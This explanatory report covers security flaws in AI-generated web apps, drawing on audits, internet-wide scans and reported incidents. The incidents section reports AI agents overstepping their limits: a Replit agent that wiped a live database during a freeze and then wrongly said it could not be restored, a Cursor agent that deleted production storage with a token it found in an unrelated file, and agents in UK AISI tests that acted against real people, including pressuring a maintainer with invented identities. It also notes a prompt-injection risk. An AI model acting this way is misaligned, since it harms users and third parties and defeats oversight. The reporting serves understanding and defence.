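| Memory | Incomplete change | A new check protects new functions but not old ones | 110 | 66% |
| Memory | Forgotten task | A login goes live without its password check | 50 | 90% |
| Objective | Design for a demo | The browser stores login tokens in a form that anyone can decode | 174 | 79% |
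| Objective | Fix with a side effect | A login error leads the agent to add a second login with a fixed password | 100 | 77% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instruction | The project's guide tells the agent to hide a secret key by shifting its letters | 9 | 100% |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist, and the app carries on without encryption | 13 | 62% |
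| Knowledge | Unstated security rule | The page displays outside text without making it safe first | 658 | 58% |
| Knowledge | Step left to the user | The user publishes database backups that the agent expected them to keep private | 72 | 67% |

The groups contain 160, 274 and 752 flaws respectively. The most common failure mode, the unstated rule, has the lowest share of serious flaws. Forgotten tasks are much rarer, but nine in ten are serious because the unfinished part is often the login or access check.

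#### A check on the new functions only

In one app, the agent added a check for a valid key to a new set of functions. Simplified, the server code looked like this:

```js
// New functions, with the check
app.use('/api/v1', requireKey, newFunctions)

// Older functions, without it
app.post('/extract-frames', extractFrames)
app.post('/transcribe', transcribe)
```

The server ran `requireKey` only when the requested address started with `/api/v1`. Eleven older functions were at other addresses, so anyone could still use them without a key. Because everything kept working, an ordinary test of the app would not have revealed the problem.

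The clinic could have the same problem if the manager asked for a login to be added to a new staff page while an older address still exported the week's bookings without one. Because the new page would require a password, she would naturally conclude that the bookings were safe.

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and add an unprotected function to an app whose existing functions have a check. In another app, most of the functions for an AI feature required a login and limited the number of requests. The agent later added a function that processed items in bulk and left out both protections.

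#### A password check left for later

Another app's database had no field for passwords yet when the agent wrote the login, so the agent left itself a note:

```js
app.post('/signin', async (req, res) => {
  const user = await findUserByEmail(req.body.email)
  // TODO: check the password once the database stores one
  req.login(user)
})
```

The code looks up the account by email address and logs the visitor in without checking the password it receives. The agent never returned to the note, and the app went online in this state, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

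This flaw is easy to miss because people usually test their own app's login with the correct password and seldom try a wrong one, which would also work. The note is visible in the code, and a programmer would probably have searched for such notes before release, but the clinic's manager would have no reason to know they exist.

#### A rule that nobody stated

In a third app, the page took a reply from an outside source and wrote it straight into the page. The safe version differs by one step:

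```js
document.write(reply)              // any code in the reply runs
document.write(escapeHtml(reply))  // the reply appears as plain text
```

The missing step, called escaping, replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages, so that `<script>` becomes `&lt;script&gt;` and the browser displays it instead of running it. Without escaping, an attacker can create a link that puts their code in the app's reply, which is a form of cross-site scripting.

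Ordinary replies look the same in both versions, and someone asking for a page that shows results doesn't mention escaping. Other unstated rules are to store passwords in scrambled form and to check permissions on the server instead of in the browser. Experienced web developers know these rules but would rarely think to include them in a request. The clinic's manager couldn't include them because she doesn't know them.

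#### How far to trust the labels

Deng and colleagues' initial labels agreed well (0.82 on the same scale as before), but two readers can agree and still be wrong about the causes. The researchers had the code and its history but not the full conversations between users and agents. They acknowledge that they could recognize an insecure instruction only if it survived in the repository or in a comment, which helps explain why they found just nine such instructions.

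The same limitation may inflate the largest group, the 658 flaws attributed to rules that nobody stated. A forgotten task leaves a note behind, and a shortcut for a demo is often marked by a comment. But if the agent took a shortcut without commenting on it, or the user asked for something unsafe in the chat, the flaw could look just like one caused by an unstated rule. All 658 flaws are real, but some may have other causes.

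### 64% against 3.73%

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) gives a rate of 3.73% for broken access control, based on data from more than 2.8 million applications. The rate in the audit was 64%. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that AI-generated apps are 17 times as likely to have such flaws.

OWASP asked its contributors how many applications had each specific weakness. Broken access control covers 40 of these weaknesses, and the 3.73% appears to be an average across them. Suppose testers check 100 apps for ten weaknesses and find each weakness in four apps, with no app having more than one. The average rate is 4%, but 40% of the apps have at least one weakness. The audit's 64% is likewise the share of apps with at least one weakness.

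Individual rates can differ greatly from the average. OWASP's *A01:2021* (2021), from the previous edition, lists an average rate of 3.81% for broken access control and a maximum of 55.97%.

The search methods also differ. Most of OWASP's data comes from automated tests, which detect only some kinds of flaws, whereas each of the 200 apps received four AI audits with access to its source code. A more thorough search would find more flaws in human-written apps too.

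Deng and colleagues report OWASP's rates beside their own but warn against comparing them directly. They note that injection and authentication failures rank higher in their sample than in OWASP's, and suggest that vibe-coded apps may lack adequate checks where outside requests enter. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the rankings are weak evidence for it because they also depend on which flaws each method can detect.

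Vaughan (2026) is less careful, writing that the flaw rates in vibe-coded apps "dwarf" those in traditional software. His article relies on an earlier version of the study, which required only 85% AI authorship and collected 10,517 apps. Neither version of the study includes a flaw rate for traditional software.

OWASP added a section on vibe coding to its 2025 list. Its lead author, Tanya Janca, said there was no data showing that AI-generated code causes significantly more risk than human-written code, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. She said the section drew on community feedback and professional experience instead.

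### Which apps the result covers

All the audited apps have public source code, whereas the clinic's manager would probably keep hers private. Her app could be better or worse than these. People who publish their code may be more experienced than she is, and the requirement for documentation and at least ten changes removed the most careless projects. But many public projects are experiments whose makers had little reason to secure them. Some flaws also exist only because the code is public, such as the backup with users' email addresses and scrambled passwords that one user uploaded to GitHub.

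The sample covers only two tools, but they are very different, and apps from both were vulnerable at similarly high rates. Flaw categories also ranked similarly in the two groups (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order), as did causes (0.86). The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Lovable or Claude Code, though it may not hold for every other tool. Newer models may do better, as they did on the SusVibes tasks, but the study does not break down its results by the model that wrote each app.

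Claude Code helped build the apps and helped audit them, so it might have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Copilot's separate audits reduce this risk. Any flaws that both agents missed would make the true number of flaws higher than 1,186, so Claude Code's overlapping roles give no reason to think the 91% figure is too high.

"Deployed" means only that the app had a working public address. It may have had no users and no real data, so a student's demonstration counts as much as a clinic's booking system.

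### The two missing comparison groups

The researchers did not put comparable human-written apps through the same audits, probes and reviews, so the 91% doesn't show whether AI-generated apps are much worse than amateurs' handmade ones, about the same or better. Tracing each flaw to an AI-written change doesn't answer this either, because an AI system wrote at least 90% of every app and would account for most of the flaws even if people made mistakes just as often. The study's replay experiment, with 1,680 controlled runs, tested ways to prevent the flaws but also had no human programmers.

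The study also can't measure how much risk an internet connection adds, because every app in the audit was already online. The researchers could have audited a sample of the 7,711 web apps they had without a working public address. That would have shown whether people publish their better or worse apps, but not how often strangers find and exploit flaws in online apps, or what they gain by doing so.

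The audit does provide evidence that the flaws were exploitable in the apps as deployed. The auditors checked the live sites as well as the code, so the 1,186 flaws they counted are harder to dismiss as theoretical than a benchmark score would be. But they started with the source code, and a stranger looking at a private app like the clinic's would have to find the same flaws from outside.

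## Scans of apps on the live internet

Several security companies have tested AI-generated apps from the outside, without the source code that the auditors of the 200 apps had. They scanned far more apps than the auditors did, but examined each one only briefly.

### What a scanner can see

A typical scanning program opens an app's page as any visitor would. If the page queries Supabase directly, the program takes the publishable key from the page's code, requests a few rows and records the response.

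Suppose the program does this to the clinic's app. The table of free slots returns rows, as it should. If the table of appointments also returns rows, strangers can read why patients saw the doctor. The program gets rows in both cases, so someone has to look at the contents, or at least the column names, to tell whether the app is exposing private data. Even a table of names and phone numbers may contain only patients the manager made up.

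Some scanners skip this step. perufitlife's *supabase-security --discover*, a public list of scan results, records a "confirmed leak" whenever an anonymous request returns at least one row, so it would count the clinic's free slots as a leak. The page also offers a full audit for $99.

Scans also miss real exposures. A scanner without an account gets no data from a table that every signed-in user can read. It also gets an empty reply from an unprotected table that has no rows yet. Scans can therefore overstate the problem in some apps and understate it in others, and these errors may not cancel out.

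### One result and three percentages

In November 2026 the German security firm Crissy Field published a scan of 159,041 Lovable projects. According to Cybernews, it sent only read-only requests, using the key that each page gives every visitor. It could read email addresses on 7,403 sites, and the percentage this represents depends on which projects one counts:

| Projects counted | Number | Share with readable email addresses |
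|---|---|---|
| All Lovable projects in the sample | 159,041 | 4.7% |
| Those using Supabase | 34,545 | 21% |
| Those that returned records when loaded | 24,664 | 30% |

All three percentages are correct. The 4.7% describes Lovable projects in general, including many that may have no database to expose. The 21% is more relevant to the clinic's manager, because her app stores bookings in Supabase. The 30% covers only projects already known to return some records, so it would exaggerate her risk.

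The scan also found that 71% of the projects using Supabase returned records without a login. Many apps are supposed to do that, since a restaurant's site has to load its menu and the clinic's app has to load its free slots. Crissy Field warns that its numbers are not a rate of confirmed leaks.

A readable email address is not always a leak, since a club may publish its secretary's address on purpose. On the other hand, a table of phone numbers and medical complaints would not count toward the 7,403 if it held no email addresses.

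Some of the exposures were serious. One service provider's database returned more than 1,000 passport records, and a lifestyle forum's database returned over 200,000 chat messages and 80,000 user profiles. A property management company exposed AI-written summaries of internal emails about its tenants. These examples don't establish how many of the 7,403 sites had similar exposures.

The sample came from Common Crawl, so it probably favors apps that other web pages link to. It is also a tiny fraction of the more than 50 million projects that Lovable reports, though many of those may never have gone online. Crissy Field recommends an expert review of access permissions before an app handles confidential data, which is sensible advice but also creates work for security firms.

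### Databases chosen by their technology

Another security company, UpGuard, searched for Supabase databases regardless of who had built the apps. According to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, UpGuard's researchers compiled about 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase, partly from BuiltWith, a service that identifies the technology behind websites. They tried to read a table called "users" on each domain and could read tables in 16,326 databases. More than half of these contained personal data, and a smaller share held passwords or login tokens.

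If each domain has its own database, the 16,326 databases are about 5.4% of the domains, and between 2.7% and 5.4% of the domains exposed personal data. Crissy Field could read email addresses in 21% of Supabase projects. The difference doesn't show that Lovable's apps are four to eight times worse than other Supabase apps, because the two searches worked differently. Crissy Field found email addresses in more than 10,500 tables, while UpGuard started from a single table name and could have missed private data stored under another name, such as the clinic's "appointments".

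Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas, direcciones* (2026) reports that a valet parking service in the northeastern United States exposed data on more than 100,000 customers, including number plates, tips and staff notes about them. It also reports that an African government's consulate in France exposed records of 25,000 people, including which emergency housing each of them lived in.

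UpGuard's researchers blame AI coding agents that set up databases without their users understanding the configuration. But they stress that not all the exposed systems were necessarily made with AI, according to Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026). The scan can't show how much AI contributed, because it selected sites by their database, not by who wrote them. Clubic reports that AI tools help create more than 60% of new Supabase databases. If people and AI tools made this mistake equally often, most of the exposed new databases would still be ones made with AI help.

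UpGuard also found better practices among European developers and more leaks in developing countries. Clubic attributes the European result to data protection law. Factors other than the coding tool therefore seem to matter. UpGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, since it describes itself as a leader in cybersecurity and risk management (UpGuard, 2026).

### What counts as a flaw

Reports of Escape's scan give its size as either 5,600 or 14,600. Both numbers come from Escape, which collected about 5,600 web apps, most of them made with Lovable, and broke them down into roughly 14,600 "assets". These include the apps themselves, 6,500 hosts (named machines on the internet), and 1,280 interfaces through which programs exchange data. Counting all the assets as apps makes the sample look 2.6 times as large as it was.

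Escape found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and 175 instances of personal data, including medical records and bank account numbers. The share of affected apps can't be worked out from the number of vulnerabilities, because one app may have several. If each of the 175 instances came from a different app, about 3% of the apps exposed personal data.

Escape, which sells the scanner it used, avoided tests that could disrupt the sites and kept only high-confidence findings, so it considers its results a lower bound. This is reasonable for the apps it scanned, but not for AI-generated apps in general. Escape acknowledges that its launch directories and Reddit posts may over-represent apps whose makers promote them. It also left out sites it could identify as educational or health-related, because it had no permission to probe them, so the clinic's app would not have been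 in the sample.

Symbiotic Security, also a security vendor, puts a much higher rate in the headline of *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps. 98% had security flaws* because it defines a flaw more broadly, as any issue its scan found. Only 26 apps had none. But just 39 apps, or 3.6%, had tables that anyone with the public key could read in full.

The company also reports that 172 of the apps let anyone delete records. It would be strange for four times as many apps to allow deletion as reading. To avoid deleting real data, a scanner may send a deletion request that matches no rows. Postgres then deletes nothing and reports no error, which is also what happens when row-level security hides every row. In a project with Supabase's old default grants, a protected table could therefore look the same as an open one. If Symbiotic tested this way, some of the 172 may be false alarms.

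### Apps that anyone can open

Two other scans looked for apps that open without a login, whatever database they use. Red Access, an Israeli security company, found about 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44 or Replit, or hosted on Netlify. Fewer than 380,000 of these are apps, because the count also includes databases and related infrastructure, according to *5,000 vibe-coded apps just proved shadow AI is the new S3 bucket*.

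Accounts of the scan also differ on how many of the assets exposed sensitive data. Axios reports that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data, which is 1.3% of the total. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news digest, reports instead that more than 5,000 apps that seemed to belong to companies had virtually no authentication, and that about 40% of those exposed sensitive data. That would be roughly 2,000 apps, or 0.5% of the assets.

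Axios opened several of the apps itself and confirmed that they exposed information such as a Brazilian bank's internal financial data and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers. Red Access also reported a hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Another app contained much less sensitive information, a couple's plan for a vacation in Belgium with their hotel and dinner reservations.

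The exposures were therefore real, but nobody outside Red Access seems to have checked the total. Lovable, Base44 and Replit complained that they had not received a list of the affected apps or users. Red Access found the apps while doing research for its customers on employees' unapproved use of AI tools, so it profits from companies' worry about such exposures.

The other scan covered apps built with Grok, the AI assistant made by SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that the security company Claroc found 37,571 of these apps and could open 35,578 (95%) without signing in. Most were games, landing pages and calculators, which people usually want to be public. About one in ten of the open apps contained internal business or personal data, and Claroc rated roughly 2%, or about 700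 apps, as serious.

The serious cases included an intensive care briefing on a single patient and a contractor's timesheet whose code contained every employee's password. Staff at X and SpaceXSI built 24 of the open apps, including an onboarding plan marked confidential, so inexperience with the technology can't explain all the exposures.

Claroc found the apps partly through records of domain name lookups, which a visitor's computer makes when it opens a site. Grok suggests four random words as an app's name, which are hard to guess, but the name can end up in a searchable database once someone visits the app. This method may find open apps more often than apps that only their owners use, since open apps get more visitors and so generate more lookups.

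Claroc loaded only the first page of each app, so it would have missed any data further inside. Claroc also built two apps with invented data to see what Grok protects by default. The first was a contact list with no login, and a stranger could add entries to it. The second was a customer list, to which Grok added buttons for signing in with Google or X. But when someone signed in, the app's code added them to the team before checking whether they were a member, so the check always passed. An outsider who signed in with a Google account could view every customer, edit one record and delete another.

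The clinic's manager would probably take those buttons as proof that the list was private. A scanner that never signs in can't detect the fault either.

### None of 200 start-up sites

Most scans have no comparison group. One scan with a comparison group found a critical problem in 64 of 1,169 AI-generated apps (5.5%) and in none of 200 start-up companies' sites.

Finding no sites with a critical problem in a sample of 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 1.5%. At that rate, a random sample of 200 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Since 1.5% is well below 5.5%, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

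But the choice of database could explain it. Suppose every critical finding is an unprotected Supabase table, and both groups make this mistake equally often when their pages query Supabase directly. The numbers below are invented, except for the group sizes.

| | AI-generated apps | Start-up sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites scanned | 1,169 | 200 |
| Query Supabase from the page | 60%, or 701 | 5%, or 10 |
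| Of these, share with an unprotected table | 9% | 9% |
| Expected critical findings | 63 | 0.9 |

With these numbers, the scan would find no critical problem among the start-ups about 40% of the time, even though their developers were no more careful. The other 190 start-up sites would send requests through their own servers. Those servers might return any booking whose number appears in a request, a flaw that a search for readable tables would miss. Some company sites may also be just marketing pages, with the product and its data at another address.

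Start-ups make this mistake when they use the same tools. The testing company Modern Pentest found that 28% of 107 Y Combinator start-ups exposed personal data, according to Clubic, which says the start-ups were built with Lovable. The mistake predates vibe coding. In 2024, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google Firebase websites might have leaked data online* reported that more than 900 sites had exposed about 125 million records through Firebase, Google's hosted database service.

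A fairer comparison would include only sites with the same database design and test both groups with and without an account. It would show whether AI-generated apps have worse access rules, but it would miss the risk that AI tools may add through the databases they recommend. According to UpGuard, Claude Code recommends Supabase more often than any other database. If AI tools steer beginners toward a design in which one missing rule exposes a whole table, the beginners' users face a greater risk, even if the tools write those rules as well as people do.

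### Whose job it is to restrict access

The platforms don't accept that a public app is a security failure. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that users choose whether their apps are public or private and can change the setting with a single click. Base44 said the owners of two of the allegedly exposed apps had deliberately made them public. Lovable holds creators responsible for configuring their apps, as it argued when it disputed the CVE entry about its sites. It responded to Crissy Field's scan by calling the exposures a known, industry-wide problem with how people set up Supabase.

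Supabase's security chief, Bil Harmer, similarly said that the company's projects are "secure by default" and that it shares responsibility with its customers, according to Infobae. He added that Supabase had not had access to UpGuard's research.

The platforms are right that many public apps are harmless, as most of the Grok apps were. They also can't know which data an owner wants to keep private. But their argument assumes that owners understand the choice, and the platforms have marketed their products to people who may not. In a customer story, Supabase describes Lovable's mission as letting anyone create software. According to Lovable's figures in CommunityOne's *50M Projects Built on Lovable*, 80% of its builders have non-technical backgrounds. Dor Zvi, the chief executive of Red Access, told Axios that his mother uses Lovable and that he doesn't expect her to think about "role-based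 access". He doubts that anyone can educate the whole world about security.

Public defaults make the duty harder to meet. Some of the tools in Red Access's scan made apps public unless the user changed the setting. When Claroc published its Grok apps, "Anyone with the link" was preselected, and the wording could suggest that only people who received the link would find the app. ChatGPT's app builder defaulted to "Only me", so a private default is practical, but Claroc did not scan ChatGPT apps to measure how much it helps.

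In April 2026, a researcher showed that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other users' source code and their chats with the AI system. According to Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*, Lovable acknowledged that its settings had confused people and that users had understandably thought "public" applied only to their published apps. In the past, some users had no option to make a project private.

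Supabase's claim about secure defaults is also weaker than it sounds because, as UpGuard points out, only tables made in Supabase's dashboard get row-level security automatically. AI tools usually create tables through a programming interface, and Lovable sets up its databases entirely this way, according to Supabase's customer story. The stricter default of May 2026 closes part of this gap, but it did not yet apply to existing projects when UpGuard published its results in September.

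No default setting can fully protect the clinic's app, because the app has to be public for patients to book. The manager still has legal duties to her patients when she uses a platform. But the platform knows that the app stores names and reasons for visiting, and it can test whether a stranger can read them before it lets her publish. It is reasonable to expect the platform to run that test and explain the result in plain language, because she can't do either herself.

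### New defaults and old apps

Lovable stopped making projects and chats public by default in December 2025, according to The Stack's *Lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*, and after the April report it closed off the chats that other users could still read. On May 7, 2026, Replit announced Security Center 2.0, which lets customers find risky apps among all those they manage and act on many at once. SOFX's *RedAccess finds 5000 vibe coded apps leaking corporate and medical data* notes that Replit did not say whether the tool deals with already exposed apps.

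SpaceXSI took down the 24 apps that its staff and X's had built but left other users' apps online, according to Claroc. Most open apps are open on purpose, so a platform can't simply take them all down, and fixing many of the exposed ones is up to their owners.

Warning the owners helps only some of the time. The researchers who found the exposed Firebase sites tried to notify the owners of 842 of them. About 85% apparently received the message, and 24% of those fixed the problem.

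## Reported incidents

A scanner can find data that strangers could read, but it can't detect whether anyone has taken it. Reports on individual apps sometimes show this, because someone who ran or tested the app describes what happened. In most published cases, a security researcher found a flaw and stopped after confirming it, while fewer cases are confirmed attacks. Other failures involved an agent that was able to delete live data, without any attacker.

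### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. It attracted wide attention within days of its launch in January 2026, and its founder wrote on X that he had not written any of its code. On January 31, the security company Wiz browsed the site as an ordinary visitor and within minutes found its publishable Supabase key in the page's code. Apps built on Supabase normally expose this key, but Moltbook had no row-level security, so anyone with the key could read and change every table in its database.

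Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including login tokens for 1.5 million agents. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Only about 17,000 people owned these agents, so far fewer people than agents were affected. It is less clear how many email addresses were exposed. Wiz's summary gives 35,000, but its details list more than 17,000 owners and another 29,631 people who had signed up for a planned product, which would total over 46,000 unless many people were in both groups or some owners had left no address.

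The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, and some of them contained keys for OpenAI's paid services. A stranger could have used those keys to run up charges with OpenAI, which had nothing to do with Moltbook's mistake.

Outsiders could also change data, which was arguably worse than the leak. Wiz demonstrated this by editing a live post. An attacker could have put hostile instructions into posts that thousands of agents would read, a form of prompt injection. In the clinic's app, the same fault would let a stranger erase appointments as well as read them.

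Moltbook needed four rounds of repairs:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 31, 22:06 | Wiz reports the missing rules |
| 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| February 1, 00:13 | It secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change posts |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks those changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the one with 29,631 email addresses |
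| 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |

The fixes took three hours, which is fast, but if the founder had stopped after the first round, strangers could still have read the private messages and rewritten the posts. Moltbook used one of Supabase's newer keys, which don't give access to the full list of tables, but Wiz still found some of the later tables because the database's error messages suggested correct names when Wiz guessed wrong ones.

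Wiz, which sells cloud security, reports no misuse by anyone else. However, another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, so at least two outsiders discovered it while the site was new. Anyone who used it to steal data would have had no reason to tell Moltbook.

### A login check that worked backwards

The second case is an education app that Lovable featured in its public showcase, where it had more than 100,000 views. Tech entrepreneur Taimur Khan tested it and found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical, according to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*. The app exposed more than 18,000 user records, including those of students and teachers. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware ridden apps* reports that a visitor could view all user data, delete accounts, change credit balances,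 send bulk emails and grade students' work without logging in. Khan found security flaws, not malware, despite the wording of TechRadar's headline.

The central flaw was a reversed check. According to Kapernikov's *Lovable App Exposes 18 000 Users*, which appears to repost Khan's own account, the code blocked users who had logged in and let anonymous visitors through. Such a mistake is easier to make than it sounds. In this invented example, the code is supposed to let only administrators delete an account:

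```js
if (user && !user.isAdmin) return refuse()
deleteAccount(id)
```

The first line blocks anyone who is logged in but is not an administrator. If the clinic's manager tests the function, it correctly blocks her as an ordinary user and works when she is an administrator. But a visitor who hasn't logged in has no `user` record, so the check doesn't block them and the deletion goes ahead. To discover this, the manager would have to test her app without logging in, and people usually stay logged in while they build an app.

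Khan's tests show what an outsider could have done to the app's users, but not that anyone did it. According to SC Media, Lovable held that users are responsible for dealing with security issues before they publish. The company had made the same argument against the CVE entry about its sites. The argument is less persuasive here because Lovable was promoting this app as an example of what its product could do.

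### Attacks that took effect

The best-documented attack on AI-written code hit a decoy server run by Intruder, a company that sells vulnerability scanning. Intruder uses decoy servers to record new attack methods. According to Pizzey's *AI Vibe Coding*, the company had an AI system write the decoy, briefly reviewed the code and put the server online.

The program saved the records of each visit in a folder named after the visitor's internet address. It took that address from a line in the request that an intermediary server is supposed to fill in, but it accepted the line from anyone, so visitors could write whatever they liked there. A few weeks later, Intruder's staff noticed a folder whose name was not an address. An attacker had put hostile text in the line, and the program had used it as the folder's name.

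The attacker gained some control over how the program ran, but Pizzey found no major impact and no sign of a complete break-in. Intruder had expected attackers to compromise the server and kept it separate from sensitive systems. If the program had used the address differently, the same mistake could have let an attacker read files on the server or make it send requests to other machines.

An experienced security tester had missed the flaw in review. Intruder later ran two code scanners, Semgrep and Gosec, and neither reported it. A scanner can detect that outside text ends up in a folder name, but often can't determine whether the program has made the text safe first. Pizzey attributes the reviewer's oversight to "automation complacency", a term from aviation for the loss of attention when people monitor a machine instead of doing the work themselves. That may be right, but the review was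 also brief, and people overlook flaws in human-written code too.

Pizzey also describes using Google's Gemini to set up permissions for a cloud account. It took four rounds of corrections to get a version that didn't let an ordinary user take over the whole account. The first version did everything the task required, and Gemini gave no warning of the flaw. Intruder's staff caught it because they knew what to look for, but the clinic's manager would not have known.

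Evidence for a second attack is much weaker. AInauten's *AI coding agents accidentally introduced vulnerable dependencies* summarizes one developer's report of finding a cryptominer, a program that uses someone else's computer to earn cryptocurrency. The developer had built most of the app with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker got in through CVE-2025-29927, a known flaw that lets visitors skip some access checks in apps built with Next.js, a popular website framework. The first symptom was a processor running near full capacity while the site had few visitors.

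If the account is accurate, the AI tools' mistake was to install an outdated version of Next.js that already contained the flaw. Skipping an access check doesn't by itself let a stranger run programs on a server, so the check must have protected a function that did. No independent investigation has confirmed the developer's explanation. The known damage in both attacks was small, and neither account mentions stolen personal data.

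### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit and posting about it on X. He had declared a freeze and told Replit's agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told him he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature, and it worked.

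When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. That reply was generated after the event, so it is poor evidence of the cause. The agent could run commands on the live app's database, and the freeze existed only as an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

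A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it on X. He was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment when the agent ran into a problem with credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took seconds.

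Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete storage. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too, and Crane's most recent separate copy was three months old. Customers arrived to collect cars that the rental companies no longer had bookings for. Crane helped the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and added a delay to this kind of deletion.

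| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's error | It changed live data during a freeze | It deleted storage to fix a credential problem |
| The permission that made this possible | The agent could write to the live database | A token for web addresses could also delete storage |
| What determined the loss | A working rollback, which the agent said would fail | Backups stored in the same volume as the data |
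| What changed afterwards | Separate test and live databases | A delay before deletion |

The agents made comparable errors, but PocketOS's customers suffered more because the backups disappeared with the data. Neither agent could have deleted anything with a read-only account. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of research on vibe coding security, similarly concludes that the central risk is the growing authority of AI agents combined with limited oversight.

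Both founders' accounts may be one-sided, since each was a customer in dispute with a supplier, but the suppliers' repairs support the main facts. Taking the two apps off the public internet would not have prevented either deletion, because no outsider was involved and the agents caused both deletions through their own connections to live systems.

### Agents under test on the real internet

In 2026, agents also reached external systems that their operators had not intended them to access. The most detailed public count comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were supposed to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took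 a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI reports that some of the 19 actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, but its investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

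AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The public versions of these models don't run under those conditions, and AISI has no clear indication of similar behavior outside tests.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are not reliable rates, even for this test. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, so the runs influenced each other. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its limits.

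The faulty prompt can't fully explain this behavior, since in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI does not yet know how well the agents understood that their targets were real.

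AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behavior had started three days earlier, on July 25. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It also promised monitoring during each run, better checks that tasks are solvable, and finer control over internet access, which its other evaluations already had. On October 1, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made since.

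In another case OpenAI disclosed, the testing company Irregular told models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. GPT-5.6 Sol then exploited a basic flaw in a real website, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. The company distinguishes this case from its earlier Hugging Face incident, in which agents escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

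The clinic's agent would have its filters on and would be moving appointments, not trying to break into a network, so these tests don't predict how it would behave. They are still relevant to what its internet connection would allow. AISI opened its connection for downloading tools, but the same connection allowed an agent to contact strangers. If the manager gives her agent general internet access to look up a hospital's phone number, the agent will be able to do much more than that.

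### What the Vibe Security Radar counts

Individual cases can't show how many flaws AI tools have introduced. Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to count some of them with the Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker of known vulnerabilities in AI-written code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The Radar takes a public security advisory and finds the code change that fixed the flaw.
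2. It looks up which earlier change had introduced the faulty lines.
3. It searches this earlier change for traces of 40 AI tools, such as a note naming Claude as co-author or a bot's email address.
4. A language model examines the fix and the earlier change, and judges whether the earlier change caused the flaw.

The last step matters because an AI tool may have edited the same file without causing the problem. The second step probably works best when the fix replaces a faulty line. If the flaw is a missing access check, the fix may only add lines, leaving no older line that clearly caused the flaw.

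In its latest figures, which cover May 1, 2025 to March 24, 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, 43 of them critical or high in severity. One was in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that could restrict who sent it messages. OpenClaw compared the sender's display name with the list of approved account numbers, so anyone could get through by changing their display name to an approved number.

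The Radar's 78 confirmed cases, 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories, leave out an unknown number of flaws in AI-written code. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, so the Radar could trace at most about 11,200 of them. Even among those, it can't recognize AI-written code if the tool left no sign of its use or someone removed that sign. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, said that its confirmed cases, then 74, could be viewed as a lower bound and not as a ratio, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

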